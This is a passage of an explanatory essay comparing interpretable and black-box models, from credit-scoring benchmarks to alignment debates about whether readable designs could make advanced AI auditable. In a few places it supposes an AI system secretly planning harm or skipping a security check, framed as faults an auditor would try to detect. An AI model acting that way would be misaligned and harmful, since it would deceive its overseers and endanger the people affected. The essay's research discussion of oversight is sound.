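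On average, people did about as well with the black boxes as with the interpretable models, and the differences on both tasks were not statistically significant. People predicted the output best with the random forest, shown without SHAP scores for the student data and with them for the housing data. They were worst at naming the most important feature when they saw the decision tree, because they often chose the feature at the top of the diagram. They also found the interpretable models more confusing than the black boxes.

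This is good evidence that a diagram or formula doesn't automatically help the people who receive it, but weaker evidence that they could check a random forest. A teacher can guess that a model will flag a student who has failed several classes without knowing how the model works. Slack and colleagues avoided this problem by using meaningless letters as inputs. Bell and colleagues write that people could understand what the black box did without necessarily understanding how it worked. They did not ask anyone to follow its calculation or find a mistake in it. They also acknowledge that the question about the most important feature confused some participants, who thought it referred to the single case in front of them.

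XGBoost had the 0.07 lead on houses, but participants in the user study saw the random forest instead. The random forest only tied in precision with the best interpretable model they saw, at 0.70 for students and 0.78 for houses. The study therefore doesn't identify a model that was both clearly more precise than the interpretable ones and equally easy to understand.

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, tested the ranking of model types in charts like DARPA's. They combined several such charts into one, which ranks deep networks highest for performance, followed by tree ensembles, support vector machines (which separate classes with the boundary farthest from the nearest examples), decision trees and linear regression, and reverses that order for explainability. They then measured the performance of all five types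 on a simple dataset and a more complex one, and asked people without technical knowledge of the models to rate each model's explainability.

In the ratings, the trade-off was much less gradual than the smooth curve shown in the charts, and it depended on the situation, including how complex the data were. In Herm's dissertation, the models fall into three groups by explainability. If users see only three levels, researchers can choose the most accurate model within a level without losing perceived explainability. An earlier version of the study by Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion with four datasets covering both high-stakes and low-stakes uses.

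In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues added different kinds of explanation to a high-performing complex model. The explanations could improve the model's ratings, but their type made a large difference. The ratings measure how explainable a model seems, which matters if a company wants employees to use it. They don't show whether employees could find a mistake, and the heatmap study by Baer and colleagues found that people's sense of understanding can be wrong.

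### Larger comparisons

Studies with more datasets better show how strong an interpretable baseline can be. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After extensive tuning, which took 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. But they themselves judged interpretability, by examining the models' plots, so the study is better evidence about accuracy than about whether other people can use the models.

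*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers a wider range of interpretable models on 137 regression datasets and 79 classification datasets. The researchers gave each model up to 50 rounds of tuning per setting and limited decision trees to six levels.

On the regression datasets, the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, performed about as well in direct comparisons. Linear models did much worse, so a paper that uses linear regression as its only interpretable baseline will often overstate how much performance is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

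On the classification datasets, the explainable boosting machine did slightly better than the rest, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly. The others performed about equally well overall, but which one did best varied by dataset. The researchers tried to predict the best model from properties such as the number of records, the number of features and how much the classes overlapped, with almost no success. Anyone who wants a strong interpretable classifier therefore has to try several.

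The study also shows how a tuning choice can reverse a ranking. The paper that introduced IGANN, an additive model built with neural networks, found that IGANN could beat the explainable boosting machine, but it had set the number of interactions in the explainable boosting machine to zero. In the newer study, without this restriction, the explainable boosting machine often did better.

These rankings can't show how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model, because the study didn't include a black-box model. It compares model sizes only within a type, since the researchers think interpretability can't be compared objectively across types. Optimal sparse trees, for instance, had far fewer nodes than ordinary decision trees and were only slightly less accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train.

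*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compares a new additive model with 29 other methods for regression and 32 for classification on TALENT, a large collection of tabular tasks. The model ranked in the top third for both. This is impressive for an additive model, but a rank doesn't show how much less accurate it is than the best method. The model also includes interactions among several features, which people may find harder to read than a separate curve for each feature.

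The same study tested the models on data that differed from the training data and found that the additive models had an advantage over LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees. This matters to a bank that trains a model in good years and uses it in a recession. If the complex model loses more accuracy in a recession than the additive one, a comparison made in good years overstates how much accuracy the bank would give up in a recession by using the additive model.

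### A rising ceiling

The best available model also changes over time. Most of the comparisons above use boosted trees as the complex model, but pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN are now competitive with them. These are neural networks trained in advance on many other datasets. A bank can give one data on its past borrowers and a new applicant, and get a prediction without training a new model. TabPFN was the most accurate standard model in the tests by Singh and colleagues.

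Pretrained models can raise the measured cost of interpretability even if the interpretable models stay the same. On the bank's data, the best network scored 0.85 and the additive model scored 0.83, a cost of 0.02. If a pretrained model scored 0.87, the cost would rise to 0.04. Older papers that found no cost may therefore be out of date, especially if their strongest model was boosted trees.

Pretrained models might also improve interpretable ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained models to choose which interactions an additive model should include. A person can read the plots for only a few pairs of features, but if the pretrained model picks the right pairs, the additive model can become more accurate and still be short enough to check.

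### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison starts with similar effort on both models. Researchers should report how many settings they tried for each, how long they searched and which options they ruled out. Preparing the features should count as effort too, since it caused most of the difference between the two logistic regressions in the paper by Dervovic and colleagues. The complex model should also be current.

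The comparison should also include the uncertainty in the gap. Suppose the bank tests two models on 1,000 applicants, and exactly one model is right on 80 of them. If the models are equally accurate overall, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 0.018 in either direction. A reported gap of 0.01 would therefore be compatible with no real difference in accuracy.

Researchers should report the interpretable model's size beside its accuracy, including both the total number of weights, leaves or rules and the number a person needs for one case. They should also say who is supposed to check the model and how much time that person has. They can then plant errors, such as a reversed effect or a wrong threshold, in models of different sizes and measure how many the checkers find.

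A single interpretable model gives only one point, so it is better to report the best accuracy at each size. The bank's results might look like this, with 0.85 as the accuracy of the best complex model:

| Number of rules (invented results) | Best accuracy found | Cost | Planted errors found by loan officers in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 90% |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 55% |
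| 300 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 10% |

If the bank wants its officers to find at least 90% of the errors, it can use the model with ten rules and give up 0.04 in accuracy. An auditor with a month might find as large a share of the errors in a model with 300 rules, which would reduce the loss to 0.01. Researchers who lack the resources to test readers can still publish the first three columns. A bank could then run its own test to see how much accuracy it would give up for a model its staff can check.

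## Alignment arguments that rest on the comparison

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, also compare interpretable models with neural networks, but they argue about systems far more capable than a loan model. Nobody has run a test like the bank's on those. The main argument goes like this:

1. People cannot check the reasoning of large neural networks.
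2. People can check some other kinds of model.
3. Those other kinds could become capable enough, at a cost developers could bear.
4. So developers who care about safety should build them instead.

The evidence so far mostly supports the first premise, although researchers have traced small circuits for narrow tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were "black boxes", and names Chris Olah as one of the first to try to open them systematically. The harder disputes are about the second and third premises.

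### Who has made the argument

A neural network stores its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, popularized the complaint that these matrices are inscrutable. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), he writes, "We've got no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices". He adds that graphs of a network's attention don't help answer whether it was planning to kill us.

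Those remarks state the first premise but not the others. MIRI came closer to the whole argument in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, where its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that the institute was looking for new foundations for AI "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". These would replace gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Soares acknowledged the third premise, saying that the new methods were supposed to be as widely applicable as gradient descent but not as efficient or as quick to develop, and that they would not be classifying cat pictures any time soon.

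MIRI was betting on a kind of model that did not exist yet. Soares also did not want to return to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write the rules by hand. So it would be unfair to read MIRI as claiming that a scaled-up logistic regression or decision tree would be safe.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress, and *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Soares's judgment that the new directions had "largely failed". This is weak evidence against the third premise, because MIRI expected to spend about $7 million in 2020 on all its work, and it kept the technical details private, so outsiders can't tell how good the attempt was.

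### What remains when the labels are gone

People who say that other kinds of model are easier to check often have in mind diagrams like those of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on cause and effect. In one, the season affects both the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that the labels make this diagram look more interpretable than it is, since the computer would do the same calculations if "rain" and "sprinkler" were replaced with random strings.

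A person would still understand some of it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of rain, and the sidewalk gets wet 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it doesn't. (These numbers are invented and leave out the sprinkler.) The chance of a wet sidewalk is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Someone who sees only "k7" and "x2" can do the same sum. They can also see that the season affects slipperiness only through the wet sidewalk, whatever the three variables are called. In Lipton's terms, the diagram is still simulatable but no longer decomposable. The people in Slack's experiment were in this position when they worked through models with inputs called "a" and "b".

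However, people reading random strings instead of labels would no longer be able to notice mistakes. If a programmer had accidentally swapped the 90% and the 10%, only someone reading the labeled diagram could object that rain doesn't keep sidewalks dry.

More fundamentally, Wentworth argues that a label doesn't prove what a component represents. Researchers who find a neuron that responds to trees have to check that it does so reliably. A node that a programmer has named "tree" needs the same check, but the name may tempt people to skip it. Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because everyone can at least see that its parts have no names.

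This criticism is right about concepts that a model learns, but too strong for inputs that somebody measured. The "delinquent lines" column in the bank's data means something because lenders reported overdue accounts, and a loan officer can phone a lender to check. Most interpretable baselines take only measured inputs. A general-purpose AI would also need a huge number of internal concepts that nobody has measured or named, so the readability of a small credit model is a poor guide to whether people could read a large model of the same type.

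One commenter on Wentworth's post thinks neural networks are hard to interpret because they are learned. People can interpret a network if they choose the meaning of each neuron in advance and set the weights by hand. They can likewise interpret Pearl's diagrams because a person drew them.

### Five parts against five thousand

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with most of this but thought Wentworth's title went too far, because the number of parts also matters. If a probabilistic model can solve a problem with five unlabeled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, it is obviously fair to call the network less interpretable. With a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the ratio is the same, but people can't interpret either model. The table shows how long a person would take to look at every parameter once, at ten seconds each.

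| Unlabeled parameters | Time to look at each one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50 seconds |
| 5,000 | 14 hours |
| 1 trillion | 317,000 years |
| 1 quadrillion | 317 million years |

Byrnes expects any AGI to be near the bottom of this table, whatever its type. A commenter who works on probabilistic programming, which expresses models as programs with random steps, was more hopeful because researchers can restrict such a system to learning programs whose structure makes sense to people. Byrnes accepted this for a system that recognizes handwritten characters. But a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated, and Byrnes doubted that its structure would still be readable.

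Another commenter defended probabilistic models by arguing that researchers would celebrate if they discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known method of inference on a giant diagram like Pearl's, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Someone who builds the diagram directly knows from the start that the model works this way. This gives an auditor an advantage, because they would know what each number does in the inference, though not what it refers to. So the second premise holds for small models. It may hold in a weaker form for large ones, since some kinds could be less difficult to check than others, though still not checkable.

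### Is the difficulty in the matrices or in the world?

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) argues against the third premise in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*. Animals became intelligent by growing larger networks of neurons. Engineers spent decades building specialized programs for translation, speech recognition and image recognition, and then neural networks overtook those programs within a few years. 1a3orn concludes that general intelligence probably requires a very large number of simple connected units.

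If so, matrices may be the most interpretable option we can hope for. A computer stores every weight as a number that researchers can read, and performs calculations in a fixed order. A system closer to a brain, with neurons that fire at different times or weights stored in physical devices, would be harder to study.

1a3orn also attributes the difficulty to what the network has to learn. People write about everything that exists and many things that don't, so a model that predicts their writing has to represent all of it. 1a3orn predicts that any model as good at this as today's transformers will be very hard to interpret at first, and concludes that the belief in much easier alternatives is "probably false and distracts people with fake options".

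The subject matter can't be the whole explanation, though, because design changes made both Cammarata's retrained version of the image model InceptionV1 and OpenAI's sparse transformers easier to interpret. Since both are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, they show that a network's structure matters without showing that anyone should abandon networks. 1a3orn accepts that people can make networks more interpretable than they are now.

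Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, considers the hope that someone could write a short, elegant program for intelligence and understand it completely. Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, thinks such a program may exist but would not stay elegant. It would learn and change itself until it looked like noise. Neural networks already behave a little like this. The basic rule for training one fits on a line:

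new weight = old weight − step size × (how fast the error rises with that weight)

Anyone can learn this rule in an afternoon, but it can produce billions of weights that nobody understands.

Wyeth supports the argument with a theorem that Shane Legg proved in 2006. The theorem measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Wyeth calls the overall argument "intuitive speculation", and the theorem leaves two gaps. First, a useful AI only has to learn the sequences that come up, not every sequence of a given complexity. Second, something can be complex in this sense but easy to check. A phone book has no short summary, for example, but anyone can check an entry by calling the number.

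### How far could a readable design go?

Chess is the best-known case in which hand-built knowledge worked for decades. Programmers wrote the rules a chess program used to judge a position, such as the value of a rook or the penalty for an exposed king. IBM's Deep Blue used such rules to beat the world champion in 1997. Neural networks later replaced the hand-written rules, and most of the effort to improve those rules stopped. The final gap between the two approaches therefore partly reflects how much work went into each.

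Even Deep Blue was hard to check. It could examine about 200 million positions per second, so a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 63 years to check one second of its search. Chess also has a small board and fixed rules, unlike most of what a general-purpose AI would have to handle.

Developers could also keep neural networks but divide them into parts with separate jobs and limit what the parts can pass to one another. If one part predicts outcomes and another chooses actions, an auditor worried about the system's goals can start with the part that chooses. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that any structure of this kind leaves less room for dangerous computations and gives people less to inspect. The benefit depends on each part keeping to its job, which someone would also have to check.

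The argument from computer security is better, because it doesn't require the finished system to be small. Programmers make software secure mainly by restricting how they write it. If every loop in a program runs a fixed number of times, the program is certain to stop, and a reader can tell this from the code. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by evhub (2019), Ben Pace, who helps run the AI Alignment Forum, makes a related point about turning a neural network into readable code. Even if researchers managed this, it is usually very hard to secure a large program that someone else wrote without security in mind. ("Evhub" is the username of the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.)

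Developers would still need a restricted method that can learn as much as gradient descent, which MIRI failed to find. But the search makes sense, because neural networks have difficulties, such as superposition, that don't come only from their subject matter. Wyeth recalls Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calling neural networks "cursed" in a talk.

### From a readable model to a safe one

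Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because understanding a dangerous system doesn't make it safe. A commenter on Wyeth's essay says that being well understood often just means "you know how the AI will kill you". The commenter also acknowledges that understanding can rule out particular failures. For example, if a system never assigns extreme values to unlikely outcomes, nobody can manipulate it by offering a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

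Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *AGI Ruin*. If DeepMind could see that its system was planning to kill people and refused to run it, another company might still build such a system two years later. Knowing what was wrong with the first system would not tell anyone how to build a safe one.

Safety may not require a readable model at all. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposes that people require an AI to prove that an action is safe before they allow it. The AI could be inscrutable, because a much simpler program can check the proof. People would have to trust only that program and the definition of "safe". The definition is the hard part. A bank could easily state that a loan decision must not change when the applicant's age does, but stating precisely that an action must not harm anyone is much harder. Tegmark believes that people can model even social systems precisely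 enough for this, which is a large assumption.

### A tax, or nearly free

People draw opposite conclusions from the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Some think no company can give up accuracy for interpretability unless its competitors do too. Others think interpretable models lose almost no accuracy, so developers have no excuse for building black boxes.

In 2019, Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, held a moderate version of the first position. He hoped people might use AI as a "microscope". They would train a model to make predictions, look inside it to see what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of letting the AI act. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he agreed that this was unlikely to be competitive.

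In the comments on evhub's post, Olah gives an example of the problem. The team had found a group of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curved surfaces, which suggested a good place to add more neurons. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and built a much better model.

A more extreme version is attributed to the writer Gwern in the discussion of Wentworth's post: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." Byrnes called this an exaggeration, since the handwriting recognizer is useful, and suggested "too simple to be sufficient for AGI" instead.

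In the same discussion, the commenter who works on probabilistic programming came closest to the second position, and thought that interpretability might reduce capability for some tasks, such as picking up fine visual patterns, but not for others, such as learning how the parts of furniture fit together. A reply to Gwern's rule lists the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software and a simulator of epidemics as evidence that large models can be both useful and readable. No one person understands the whole of any of these programs, but people wrote them and can divide up the work of checking them.

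These are good counterexamples to Gwern's rule. They are weaker evidence about how much performance is lost by requiring interpretability, because nobody compared them with a neural network on the same task. They also depend on knowledge that people already had, such as the physics of light. The reply conceded that automatic methods for writing such programs were still at an early stage. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, which makes this approach more promising, but people would still have to check what the AI wrote.

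Someone who thinks interpretability requires giving up a lot of capability might overstate the loss by comparing the best network with an old rule-based program. Someone who thinks there is almost no loss might choose a capable system as the baseline, call it interpretable because of its type, and so understate how much capability is lost.

The first error is easy to make because researchers have put much more work into neural networks than into the alternatives. Seet and colleagues risk the second error by basing part of their argument for safer AI hardware on the interpretability of tree ensembles.

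Even a correct figure for the extra computation that OpenAI's sparse models need would not show whether companies could bear it. Few would accept it voluntarily, but a law that applied to all of them could change that.

### Olah's curve

Olah uses a graph to suggest that capability and interpretability may not simply trade off. It plots how easy a model is to interpret against how powerful it is. As *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes it, the curve starts high, with simple models such as linear regression. It falls for slightly stronger models, which can't represent the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. It rises again as models learn clearer concepts, until they reach roughly human ability. Beyond that it falls again because the concepts, though still clear, become alien to people.

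If the curve is right, AI systems might become easier to check as they approach human ability, which would weaken the first premise of the argument against neural networks. But Olah explains in a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* that the curve was drawn for a talk around 2017 as a "vague intuition", based on experience with a handful of image models rather than on measurements. Among networks that recognized handwritten digits, one with no hidden layer was easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer was very hard. Larger networks were perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet was noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 was easier still. Olah calls these observations "not rigorous / not systematic" and suggests several other explanations for them, including overfitting and quirks of image models.

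The simple end of the curve rests on one researcher's impression of a single kind of linear model. For the standard set of handwritten digits, such a model has 784 input pixels and ten possible answers, so it has 7,840 weights. A person can display the weights as ten pictures and see roughly which pixels count toward each digit, but working out a prediction by hand would be tedious. Neighboring pixels are also closely correlated, so some weights may mislead a reader, as Haufe and colleagues describe.

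Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the later part of the curve on people. They used nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and recruited more than 1,900 participants online. For each unit in a model, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new images would activate it more, so random guessing would be right half the time.

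With natural images as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, even though the models' accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest designs did slightly worse. Scores also fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme images. These results are good evidence against a steady rise in interpretability after InceptionV1. They don't test the earlier parts of the curve, because the study did not include AlexNet or any simple model, and it measured single units instead of whole models.

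Language models don't seem to follow the curve either. Nanda points out in the discussion of the "valley" that tiny transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas Olah had found tiny image networks very hard. Another commenter suggests measuring the total ability people can explain rather than the share of the model they can explain. Suppose researchers can explain all ten skills of a tiny model and 5% of the 1,000 skills of a large one. The large model is less interpretable by percentage, but researchers understand 50 of its skills, compared with ten in the tiny model. An auditor would still have to worry about the 950 skills that researchers can't explain.

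### Comparing models at equal capability

To test the second and third premises together, researchers would have to compare models that can do the same work. They could choose a set of difficult tasks and a target score, then try to build a system of each kind that reaches it. They could then plant the same faults in each system, such as a tendency to skip a security check, and give auditors a fixed time to find them. They should also report how much computation each system needed, because the third premise is about the resources required.

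Results on small datasets can't replace this test. The columns in credit data already have names, so researchers avoid the problem of learned concepts that Wentworth raises. Credit data are also noisy, which leaves complex models little to gain. Language gives them much more to learn, so a simple model that matches them on credit data may fall far behind on text. An auditor of a powerful AI would also have a harder question than a loan officer checking whether one prediction is sound, because the auditor wants to know whether the system is planning something it hasn't done yet.

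An interpretable model can also become unreadable when it is made as capable as a network. The bank's network has three inputs and two layers of 64 units, each of which replaces negative values with zero. A programmer can convert it into a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs, if the tree can branch on weighted sums of the inputs and each leaf can contain a formula. The first layer can divide the possible applicants into at most 43,745 regions, and the second can divide each of those into as many again, so the tree could need up to 1.9 billion leaves. Most trained networks would need far fewer, but being a tree would not be enough to make the result interpretable.

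OpenAI's study of sparse transformers comes closest to the right design, because it compares models of equal ability. But the models were small, and the researchers counted connections instead of asking auditors to find faults. Both kinds of model were also neural networks, so the study can't show whether an alternative to neural networks would do better. If researchers include such an alternative and it can't reach the target score, they should publish the best score it reached and how much work they put into it, because anyone defending or rejecting the third premise would need both figures.
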